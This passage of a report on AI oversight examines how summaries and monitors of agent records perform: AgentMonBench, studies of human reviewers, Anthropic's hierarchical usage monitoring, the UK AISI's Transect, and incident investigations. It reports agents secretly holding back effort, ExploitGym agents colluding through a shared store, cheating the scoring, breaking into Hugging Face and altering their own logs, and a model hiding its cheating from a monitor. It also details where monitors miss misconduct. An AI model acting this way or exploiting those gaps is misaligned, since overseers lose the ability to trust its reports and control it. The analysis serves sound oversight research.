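The score and the accuracy of the answers both rose with the size of the compressor. On questions about long patient histories, compressors with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) led to up to 3.1 times as many correct answers as those with 1 to 1.5 billion. Increasing the compressor from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60 percent, while increasing the predictor from 70 to 405 billion raised it by at most 12 percent. If this carries over to oversight, improving the summarizer will help more than improving the reader, at least once the reader is reasonably capable.

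How well the score predicts performance is less clear. For summaries of web pages by Llama models, the correlation with perplexity was −0.84. Perplexity measures how improbable the correct answer seems to a model, so lower is better, and the score accounted for 71 percent of its variation. For accuracy, He and colleagues instead fitted curves of the form

D(R) = C e^(−bR) + D₀,

where R is the information per token, D is the share of wrong answers and D₀ is the share that remains however much information each token carries. These curves slope downwards as expected. But larger models tend to be better at everything, so the two quantities could rise together without one being a reliable guide to the other.

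The estimate also has a ceiling of log N, because the average inside the second logarithm includes the summary's own document. For the 20 patient histories in the test, the ceiling is about 4.3 bits, enough to identify one history among 20. The larger Qwen and Gemma compressors reached it. A summary that gave the patient's name but left out the diagnosis could reach it too. In the running example, identifying one record among 10,000 takes about 13 bits, and a summary could provide that much information without mentioning a deleted backup. So although a low score is a bad sign, a high score doesn't show that the summary contains what a reviewer needs.

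The compressors' errors confirm that identifying the right document is not enough. In 36 percent of the errors the condensed text gave a wrong answer, in 33 percent it contained no answer, and in 30 percent it left out some of the necessary details, even though the compressor had the question in advance. When asked where a patient's cancer had spread, one compressor named two sites and described the rest as "multiple metastases", though the file also listed the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bones.

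### Finding the decisions a person should check

A summarizer for oversight must do more than answer a known question. It has to recognize which of an agent's many choices a person would want to know about. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this ability for software projects, called AgentMonBench. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

| Part | What the researchers did | What the model has to find |
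|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 requirements from task descriptions but left the code unchanged | Behaviour of the code that the description no longer specifies |
| SilentSwap | Made 500 changes to code, five per project, that pass all existing tests | Behaviour that contradicts the description |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off real coding sessions just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user objected to |

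A deleted requirement might be the rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of models. A silent change might replace exact answer matching with a looser comparison. In one of the real sessions, the agent's clean-up step could delete data the user wanted to keep.

The main score for SpecGAP is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed requirements and unfounded findings. Each finding earns 1 point for a full match with a deleted requirement and half a point for a partial one. If w is the total, precision is w divided by the number of findings, recall is w divided by the number of deleted requirements, and

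F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a model reports ten findings, and three of them fully match three of the five deleted requirements, its precision is 0.3, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.4.

For SilentSwap, the localization score measures how much the lines of code the model points to overlap with the changed lines. The score is zero if the model names the wrong file or function. For FeedbackTrace, two language models judge whether the reported decision is the one the user objected to, again with half a point for a partial match. The evidence hit rate is the share of sessions in which the model cites at least one passage that establishes the decision.

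Sun and colleagues tested eight models with the ordinary material and then with a rearranged version. Each cell in the table gives the number for the ordinary material first and the rearranged version second.

| Model | Deleted requirements (F1) | Silent changes (localization) | Decision in a real session | Evidence hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.57 |
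| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.26 → 0.28 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.61 |
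| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.51 → 0.57 |

With the ordinary material, the best model scored only 0.51 on the real sessions, even though every model's instructions included the statement that each session contained a decision worth checking. The models ran with reasoning off or set to low, so these scores may understate what they can do with more computation.

An ordinary program produces the rearranged version without a language model. For real sessions, the program gives each of the agent's messages and tool calls an identifier. It groups them by activity, so that the user's request, the agent's actions and its reply appear together, and then groups the activities by task. The model reads these groups instead of one long chronological log, and each item links to its source. This raised every model's evidence hit rate, by 3 to 12 percentage points. It helped particularly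 with long sessions; in the longest third, the average hit rate of three models rose from 42 to 53 percent.

Source links did less to help the models understand what they had found. Sun and colleagues traced the remaining failures of three models and found that the relevant passages had been in view in every failure from the real sessions and in roughly 70 to 80 percent of failures from the other two parts. Better retrieval alone would therefore not have fixed most of these errors.

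### False alarms and decisions that nobody noticed

The main scores don't measure how often a model raises false alarms, so Sun and colleagues gave three of the models 50 real sessions with a decision worth disclosing and 50 without one. With the rearranged material, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 percent of the sessions that had such a decision, but also 84 percent of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16 percent of the sessions without such a decision, but only 54 percent of those with one.

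Applied to the 10,000 records of the running example, these rates would make either model worse than no summarizer at all:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious acts flagged, out of 100 | 94 | 54 |
| Innocent records flagged, out of 9,900 | 8,316 | 1,584 |
| Loss from opening flagged records | 8,410 | 1,638 |
| Loss from missed acts | 6,000 | 46,000 |
| Total | 14,410 | 47,638 |

Reading everything would lose 10,000 units. The rates may not carry over to coding sessions, where most decisions are milder than a break-in and may be harder to tell from routine work. But the calculation shows why an evaluator needs both rates.

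Another limitation of the real sessions is that a decision could enter the collection only if a user noticed it and objected, so the test leaves out decisions that users missed. The silent changes partly make up for this because they pass every existing test, but the researchers had a model invent them.

Sun and colleagues also tested the method on OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, in five research tasks with a known trap. In one, Codex adopted a new version of a classifier because its accuracy had risen from 71.7 to 75 percent. When the researchers added a review step with access to the linked evidence, Codex found that 8 of the 80 new training examples came from the data used to measure accuracy. It told the user and kept the old version. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review step and in none without it, but it attempted each task only once in each condition.

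### People checking an agent's work

Human reviewers can also overlook information that is in front of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in total.

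In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks and supervised it through Magentic-UI, an interface that lists the agent's steps with screenshots and short summaries. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. Small errors caused these wrong results. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant believed it.

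Participants found the step-by-step display long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. Some also knowingly accepted errors. One saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. An experimenter who counts this as a missed error gives the missing recipe more weight than the participant did.

The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a text with citations explained the answer, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants identified wrong answers as wrong 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

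The participants' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An overview of the steps can encourage this mistake because it may leave out one badly executed step in a sensible plan. With the specification, by contrast, participants sometimes lost track of how the items fitted together, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other displays. One participant valued the specification for showing what the agent had been unable to find, which neither of the other displays did.

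### Clearer displays and false confidence

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. A green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement, and source links led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the usual one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

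| | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants accepted the same number of wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they no longer rejected. They found errors faster with the new display, but when they missed one, they were more confident that nothing was wrong.

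With so few participants, all of these differences are uncertain. Accuracy changed by 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94. Time taken fell by 0.65 standard deviations, but the interval includes zero. Confidence in wrong answers rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval that starts at 0.01.

Even so, the display's green ticks plausibly contributed to the increase in false confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The new layout presented the agent's claims more clearly but did not check them. Ticks taken from an independent log might have a different effect, but the study did not test this.

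There is good reason to ask participants how sure they are, as well as measuring their accuracy. Even when the number of errors stays the same, confidence matters to an organisation because a confident reviewer moes on without the checks that doubt might prompt, such as opening the record or asking a colleague.

### Doctors with a summary and the full file

The closest comparison between summaries and full records comes from medicine. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had only the hospital's files for half of the patients, and for the other half they also had a language model's summary that cited the original notes.

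The physicians answered 86.7 percent of the questions correctly with the summary and 88.1 percent without it. They took an average of 9.5 minutes per patient with it and 10.3 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the summaries could still have reduced accuracy. There were about 30 completed questionnaires in each condition, and scores varied by about 8 points from one to another. If the questionnaires are treated as independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss in accuracy of about 5 percentage points to a gain of about 3.

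The physicians could always go back to the files, so the study does not show what they would have done with the summary alone. They relied exclusively on the summary for 70 percent of the questions. They did this most often for topics such as past heart procedures and least often, 28 percent of the time, for reasons to avoid a certain type of drug. They may have chosen sensibly when to trust the summary, in which case access to the files helped keep their accuracy high. The questions also concerned facts in the files. The study did not test treatment decisions, and a physician who gets the facts right could still choose the wrong treatment.

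The summaries were probably easier to use because Verma and colleagues had decided in advance what to include. Medical experts listed items that matter in heart failure, and the model extracted these from the notes before writing each summary. An organisation that reviews agents could likewise add compulsory lines for deletions and spending to the form mentioned earlier, which already has one for permissions.

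Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, but the measured saving was only about 50 seconds per patient and could have been due to chance. Opinions are therefore a poor substitute for a test. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* relied on clinicians' ratings of summaries of simulated patient files, and the AI's version had the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. According to one AI summary, a doctor had raised a dose because the patient's diabetes was getting worse. A rater who checked the file found that the patient had simply tolerated the lower dose well and that the relevant blood test had not yet been done. Raters who have the record can catch such an error, but their ratings do not show how a doctor with only the summary would have treated the patient.

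### What model readers can stand in for

The test suggested earlier uses a careful expert to distinguish information that a summary lacks from information that its readers miss. A model can take the expert's place only if it is strong, because a weak model's failures may just reflect its own limits. For example, Qwen could not translate with summaries that Gemma used successfully. A weaker reader may be more informative, though, about whether a summary is easy to use.

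Using models as readers also allows comparisons that would be impractical with people. Gemma attempted every phrase eight times, with summaries of many lengths by three models and no memory of earlier attempts. A person who has seen the full record can't judge the summary as if they hadn't.

A model reader in these experiments has no other work to do and no choice about whether to open the record. Human reviewers get bored, trust a process because it looks reasonable, and decide for themselves what is good enough. They also know things that aren't in the record. Testing a model reader can't show how a row of green ticks will affect a human reviewer's confidence.

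Studies with people are therefore still necessary, and they need to be much larger. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 percent) with each display. If a better display raised this to 64 percent, an experimenter would need about 375 wrong answers per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, even if all the judgements were independent. If each participant judged two wrong answers with each display, the study would need nearly 190 participants.

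Few organisations could run such an experiment for every new version of a summary. An organisation could instead use AI models as readers to compare many versions, then test the best two or three on its own reviewers, using results that include known errors.

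## Monitoring systems in use: Anthropic's usage summaries and the UK's Transect

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. A request to click a button may come from a developer testing a site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that judges each request separately can't tell the two apart, because only the pattern across many requests is suspicious. Anthropic therefore added hierarchical summarization to its classifiers, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025).

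### From single interactions to a report on one user

The summarizer first condenses each interaction, meaning everything Claude received and its reply. An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary has a few hundred. A 300-token summary of a 300,000-token interaction has a compression rate of 0.001. Each summary has a fixed structure covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact instructions because doing so would make the summarizer easier to attack.

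A model can take in hundreds of these summaries at once. In the second stage, it merges them into a report, usually on a single user. The report breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

The instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the summarizer assigns one. Anthropic uses the tiers to decide what people should review. A reviewer therefore gets a verdict, the reasons for it and source links, which is the combination that the theory of condensed records and verdicts supports.

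The summarizer also has instructions to flag plainly harmful use that matches none of the examples. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the examples did not explicitly cover. This partly addresses the problem of questions nobody thought to ask. But the second stage works only from the first-stage summaries. It can recognize a click farm only if those summaries keep details that look trivial in one interaction, such as which button the user wanted clicked. Earlier experiments found that summaries of summaries tend to lose such details.

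### How reviewers check the reports

A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team first reads the report on a user. If they agree that it points to a possible violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's interactions. The cited interactions show whether the report's claims have evidence. Because the summarizer chose those interactions, the reviewer also needs the random sample to check whether the report fits the rest of what the user did. The sample is less useful for finding rare acts. If 3 of a user's 300 interactions were serious and the report cited none of them, a random sample of 20 would include at least one only about 19 percent of the time.

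Reviewers don't open any interactions if the report looks innocent. Sumers and colleagues compared the system's harm tiers with the reviewers' judgements to calculate precision and recall, then adjusted the instructions to improve both. But the reviewers had started from the reports. If a report omitted the misuse, the reviewer would probably have cleared the user too, and the comparison would have counted this as agreement. Recall measured this way can look high even if the reports omit a lot of misuse.

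Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable indicators of how people used the feature. Leaving aside known red-teamers, who attack the system to test it, the most harmful behaviour they saw was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is reassuring about misuse that the summaries can reveal, but the finding would not include any misuse they left out.

### What 98 percent completeness leaves open

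Anthropic had better evidence about the first-stage summaries because its raters could see the originals. Members of the Safeguards team compared summaries with interactions from internal red-teaming and real use, and rated whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (including everything important). They could answer "Yes", "Mostly" for minor deficiencies, "Partially" for major ones, or "No" for a summary that was misleading or lacked critical information.

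The raters found 96 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98 percent complete enough, counting "Yes" and "Mostly" answers together. These ratings are closer to what a reviewer needs than fact coverage is, because the raters considered whether important information was missing rather than how many facts were missing.

However, 98 percent is an average over all the summaries. In the running example, 100 of the 10,000 records contain a serious act. If 98 percent of the summaries are sufficiently complete, 200 are not, which is enough to include every serious record:

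| | Serious records with a complete summary | Innocent records with a complete summary | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 100 of 100 | 9,700 of 9,900 | 98% |
| Worst case | 0 of 100 | 9,800 of 9,900 | 98% |

In general, if c is the overall share of complete summaries and p is the share of records that are serious, the share of serious records with a complete summary is at least

max(0, 1 − (1 − c)/p).

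If 98 percent of all summaries are complete (c = 0.98) and 1 percent of the records are serious (p = 0.01), the guaranteed share of serious records with complete summaries is zero. If 10 percent of the records were serious, it would be 80 percent. When only 1 percent are serious, at least 99.9 percent of all summaries must be complete to guarantee complete summaries for 90 percent of the serious records.

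The worst case is unlikely, but serious records could easily have worse summaries than innocent ones, for instance if the serious records are longer and more complicated.

A separate completeness figure for serious records would rule out the worst case. Anthropic's ratings already covered red-teaming interactions, so the company could publish this figure for those in which testers attempted something serious. If raters checked 100 summaries of such interactions and found 98 complete, the true share of complete summaries would be at least about 94 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If 1 percent of interactions in ordinary use were serious, collecting 100 of them would take about 10,000 ratings.

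Even that figure would cover only the first stage. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the reports on users are harder to evaluate because they contain more abstract inferences. One way to test the whole process would be to create accounts with known serious misuse and count how many of them lead a reviewer to find it.

### An outside test with harmful tasks

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested hierarchical summarization on agents instructed to do harm. On an isolated computer, nine models attempted 52 tasks such as disabling a firewall, adding a hidden user or deleting the system logs. Four models monitored the runs, judging each step from the task instruction, the agent's actions and its written reasoning. A flag at any step counted as a detection.

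The monitors flagged an average of 77 percent of the tasks, but about 94 percent of simple malicious requests, such as one for a fake news story. When they had only the agent's actions, they flagged about 65 percent of the computer tasks. In one case, an agent copied pictures from one folder to another, which looked innocent without the instruction to do it stealthily so that someone could steal them later. A summary that lists only an agent's actions could mislead a reviewer in the same way. However, the additional text occasionally made a monitor less accurate. When an agent overloaded a processor and shut the computer down, a monitor with access to the reasoning mistook this for a legitimate stress test, but the same actions were flagged without the reasoning.

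Tian and colleagues then replaced the step-by-step judgement with Anthropic's method, in which the monitor summarizes each step and combines the summaries into a report. This improved detection by up to 13 percent. They tested it with one agent and two monitors, and the more capable monitor improved more. On 52 tasks, the largest gain is about five to seven more detections, depending on whether the 13 percent is relative or in percentage points.

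The result supports the idea that monitors judge better when they can consider the steps together. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's system, because most of these runs finished within ten steps, whereas a report on a user may combine hundreds of interactions. The 77 percent is the share of malicious tasks that the monitors flagged, although Tian and colleagues call it accuracy. A monitor that flagged every task would score 100 percent, and they give no false alarm rate for harmless tasks.

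The best result was at most about 90 percent of serious records flagged. In the running example, even with no false alarms, that would only match the sparing summarizer, which did slightly worse than reading everything. There appears to be no later outside test of the method. The models tested are several generations behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a monitor would detect now.

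### Transect's fixed categories

The UK AI Security Institute has to make sense of individual runs that can be far longer than one of Anthropic's interactions. In an earlier analysis of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, it found that at least 30 percent of one model's attempts were refusals to engage. Judged by the pass rate alone, these refusals looked like a lack of ability. The evaluators had seen some of them when reading by hand, but they learned how common refusals were from the length of the transcripts. About 30 percent of this model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and nearly all of the model's messages in them were versions of the same apology.

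Transect, which the institute released in October 2026, combines simple counts of this kind with labels from language models. Its *structural scanners* extract recorded information, such as token use and messages from the human operator, without calling a model. Its *judged scanners* use one or more models, called judges, to classify the agent's behaviour.

Before running the built-in judged scanners, an evaluator writes down the categories and their definitions. The judges must choose from this list, which stays the same for every run of the same kind of evaluation. Pilditch and colleagues want this to stop analysts from reaching a finding through a series of reasonable-looking choices that nobody else could reproduce. Anthropic's summarizer, by contrast, can flag harms outside its list. Fixed categories make runs easier to compare, but they leave the judges without a suitable label for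 an unexpected kind of misconduct.

In the worked example, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to do a machine-learning research project and write a paper about it. The main agent, or orchestrator, launched sub-agents 79 times to do parts of the work, and they generated 89 percent of the run's 13 million tokens.

Transect gave each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs an activity label, such as "Debugging" or "Writing up". It classified the sub-agents by the instructions they had received, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that the sub-agents' actual work may have differed. So the labels directly describe only the orchestrator, which produced about 11 percent of the tokens. If a sub-agent deleted files instead of checking references as instructed, the report would still classify it as checking references.

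An additional scanner recovers some of the missing activity by tracing shared files. It found 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written. The purpose remained unclear in 558 of them.

The labels for the orchestrator also have gaps. Only 2 of the 580 outputs carry the label "Hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the judges may have overlooked them because each output could have only one main label. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that a behaviour was absent. Missing labels matter even more for misconduct. An output that mainly fixes code but also copies a password could be labelled "Debugging", and a reviewer who reads only the labels would have no reason to open it.

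In one of the most informative checks, Pilditch and colleagues searched public registries for the 46 references in the agent's paper and could not confirm 18. For a human-written paper on the same problem, they could not confirm 4 of 69. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference, but the result gives a reviewer specific items to check and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work.

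### Agreement between judges

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times. All five labels for the type of research activity matched in 474 of the 580 cases, or 81.7 percent. Transect marks disagreements in grey below the timeline, so reviewers can see which labels to treat with caution and follow the source links for those.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that agreement does not establish validity (whether the labels are correct). Repetition protects against random mistakes. If a judge mislabelled an output 10 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, it would get all five attempts wrong only once in 100,000 cases. But a judge that consistently misclassifies a certain kind of act will give the same wrong label five times, and the timeline will show perfect agreement.

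Shared mistakes are a particular concern here because the judge and the agent were the same model. If Opus 4.7 classifies an unauthorized step as routine when acting, it may also do so when judging. Transect can use several different models as judges, which would expose some of these errors, although different models may also make the same mistake. To measure how often the labels are wrong, an evaluator needs labels from people who have read the same passages without seeing the judges' answers.

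### What Anthropic reported about its monitoring in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes an episode in which several agents shared a notebook. Staff mostly followed the agents' progress through automated scores, outputs and summaries. One agent recorded a concern about its task in the notebook and decided to hold back part of its effort, and other agents then did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and found the notebook entries.

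The record stated the concern in plain words, so logging had not failed. No one needed a more sensitive score either, because a score can't express an objection. Requiring each summary to include a line for concerns the agents had written down might have revealed it sooner. Slow progress prompted the search, and that signal would have been absent if the agents had held back a little less.

In another case, Anthropic missed an incident because of how it selected records. It was looking for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, relying on an AI agent's search, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. While preparing material for METR, staff came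 across this set, which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful test, like checking whether a summarizer reports planted acts, but four cases are very few. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four 1 time in 16. All four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may have been unusually similar. Claude did not review the other 472 million transcripts, so the result depends heavily on the first scan.

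In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also announced that offline monitoring, which reviews records after the event, would expand to cover most other internal use of its most capable agents. For some training environments, the company built a classifier and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The modification addresses the danger seen in the earlier mathematics experiment, where a model learned to hide its cheating from a monitor.

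### Turning internal activity into text

These systems all work from what a model writes and does. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a growing concern at Anthropic that such evidence will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Even a perfect summary cannot include reasoning that was never recorded.

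Anthropic's researchers are therefore trying to summarize the model's internal activity as well. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with an activation, a long list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one point. One model describes the activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone:

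activation → text → reconstructed activation.

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original. In rate-distortion terms, the text is the compressed message and the reconstruction error is the distortion. Unlike an ordinary summary, this text has a decoder, so a computer can measure how much of the original it preserves without a list of facts or a human rater.

Like text similarity, though, this measure may barely change when a description loses the one feature that matters to a reviewer. Training also doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers corroborated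 these findings with independent methods.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text descriptions, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A reviewer can open a record because of such a description, but shouldn't leave one closed just because the description mentions nothing suspicious.

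## An incident investigation that relied on AI readers: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them figured out how to exchange messages through a shared software store and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

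Three outside researchers investigated the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the agents' message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Even at one million tokens each, reading the transcripts at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

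The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read the analysis alone.

### Gaps in the logs

Some of the evidence was incomplete before any model read it. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a week after the period under investigation ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have edited or deleted messages. METR found failed attempts at deletion but no successful ones, and considers it unlikely that agents changed the board much. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication within the software store, but that estimate excludes what agents exchanged through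 outside services.

Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. The agents' environments sometimes reset, which erased recent history, and some transcripts ended too early. The investigators also found that agents had altered parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent.

The transcripts gave no times for individual actions either. The analysts estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a poor measure of accuracy over long stretches without one. The order of events on a given day is more reliable than the order of two particular actions.

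### Choosing transcripts by text search

Nobody had a list of the agents involved, so OpenAI found their transcripts by searching for text. For the first visit, it looked for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and eventually found about 285 transcripts.

On the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the relevant activity this set contained. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The set seemed to hold roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

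For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for the board's name in the ExploitGym transcripts and found 1,196 matches, which overlapped with the earlier set. This search could find any agent that had used the board, regardless of purpose.

The larger set changed the investigators' account of the incident. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a project stage. It was actually part of the name of an agent that had sent roughly 10 percent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, Cotra said that before the third visit the investigators couldn't tell whether the agents' orders and vetoes had any effect or were a kind of play-acting. A better summarizer could not have settled this from the first 285 transcripts, because they lacked most of the evidence.

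### What tracing 100 messages established

The investigators repeated the check on the full set of transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from July 7 to 13, leaving out files, and told an analyst to search every transcript for the action that produced each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
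| Found neither | 1 |

For 99 of the 100 messages, the set included the agent that wrote the message, so METR concluded that the agents it covered had produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. The set showed the agent writing the message in only 93 cases, so METR estimated that it captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity. In most of the other seven cases, the transcript had ended before the agent wrote the message, or a reset had erased that part of the transcript. Given chance variation in a sample of 100, the true shares could be as low as about 95 and 87 percent.

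The 93 full matches are strong evidence because a person can open the transcript and compare the recorded action with the message. The other six depend more on an analyst's judgement that, for example, a name and a topic fit. If all six attributions were wrong, the agents in the set would account for about 93 percent of the messages instead of 99, still far more than the 30 percent in the earlier set.

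Tracing counts every message equally, so it doesn't show whether the missing ones were important. It also excludes files and anything agents wrote elsewhere. It measures how much of the activity the investigators had records of, not how much they learned about, which depended on the analysts.

### What the analysts looked for

The investigators chose 12 topics, such as attacks on Hugging Face, attempts to deceive people, and attempts to warn them. For each topic, GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts piece by piece, listed the most relevant entries in each piece, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions.

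This is a form of hierarchical summarization, but the second analyst could return to the original records, unlike the note writers in Liu's chains. An entry could still drop out if the first analyst left it out or rated it low. The investigators also ran out of time to read the results, and for three of the 12 topics, including team structures among the agents, they read or used little of the analysis from the full set of transcripts.

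Another limitation, which Sloan (2026) points out in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, is that a model given questions about a set of documents answers those questions, whereas a person reading the documents also comes up with new ones. In this investigation, for example, a general search for deception on an earlier visit missed the altered records. The investigators added a separate search for them only on the third visit, after following up on other results. According to Greenblatt, the investigators were missing, until almost the end, parts of the story that they now consider key.

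The investigators also asked an analyst to look for anything interesting, without naming a topic. It found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its other claims did not hold up. An open-ended question can turn up things that nobody thought to ask about, but people then have to check more false leads.

### Errors that people caught

The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with passages from the transcripts. The analysts picked most of these passages, and the investigators chose a few at random. Greenblatt writes that the investigators checked the most important claims by hand as well as they could and asked the analysts to present their evidence clearly enough to check. Checking was slow because the agents wrote in a shorthand that made little sense without context, and the analysts' reports were often hard to follow.

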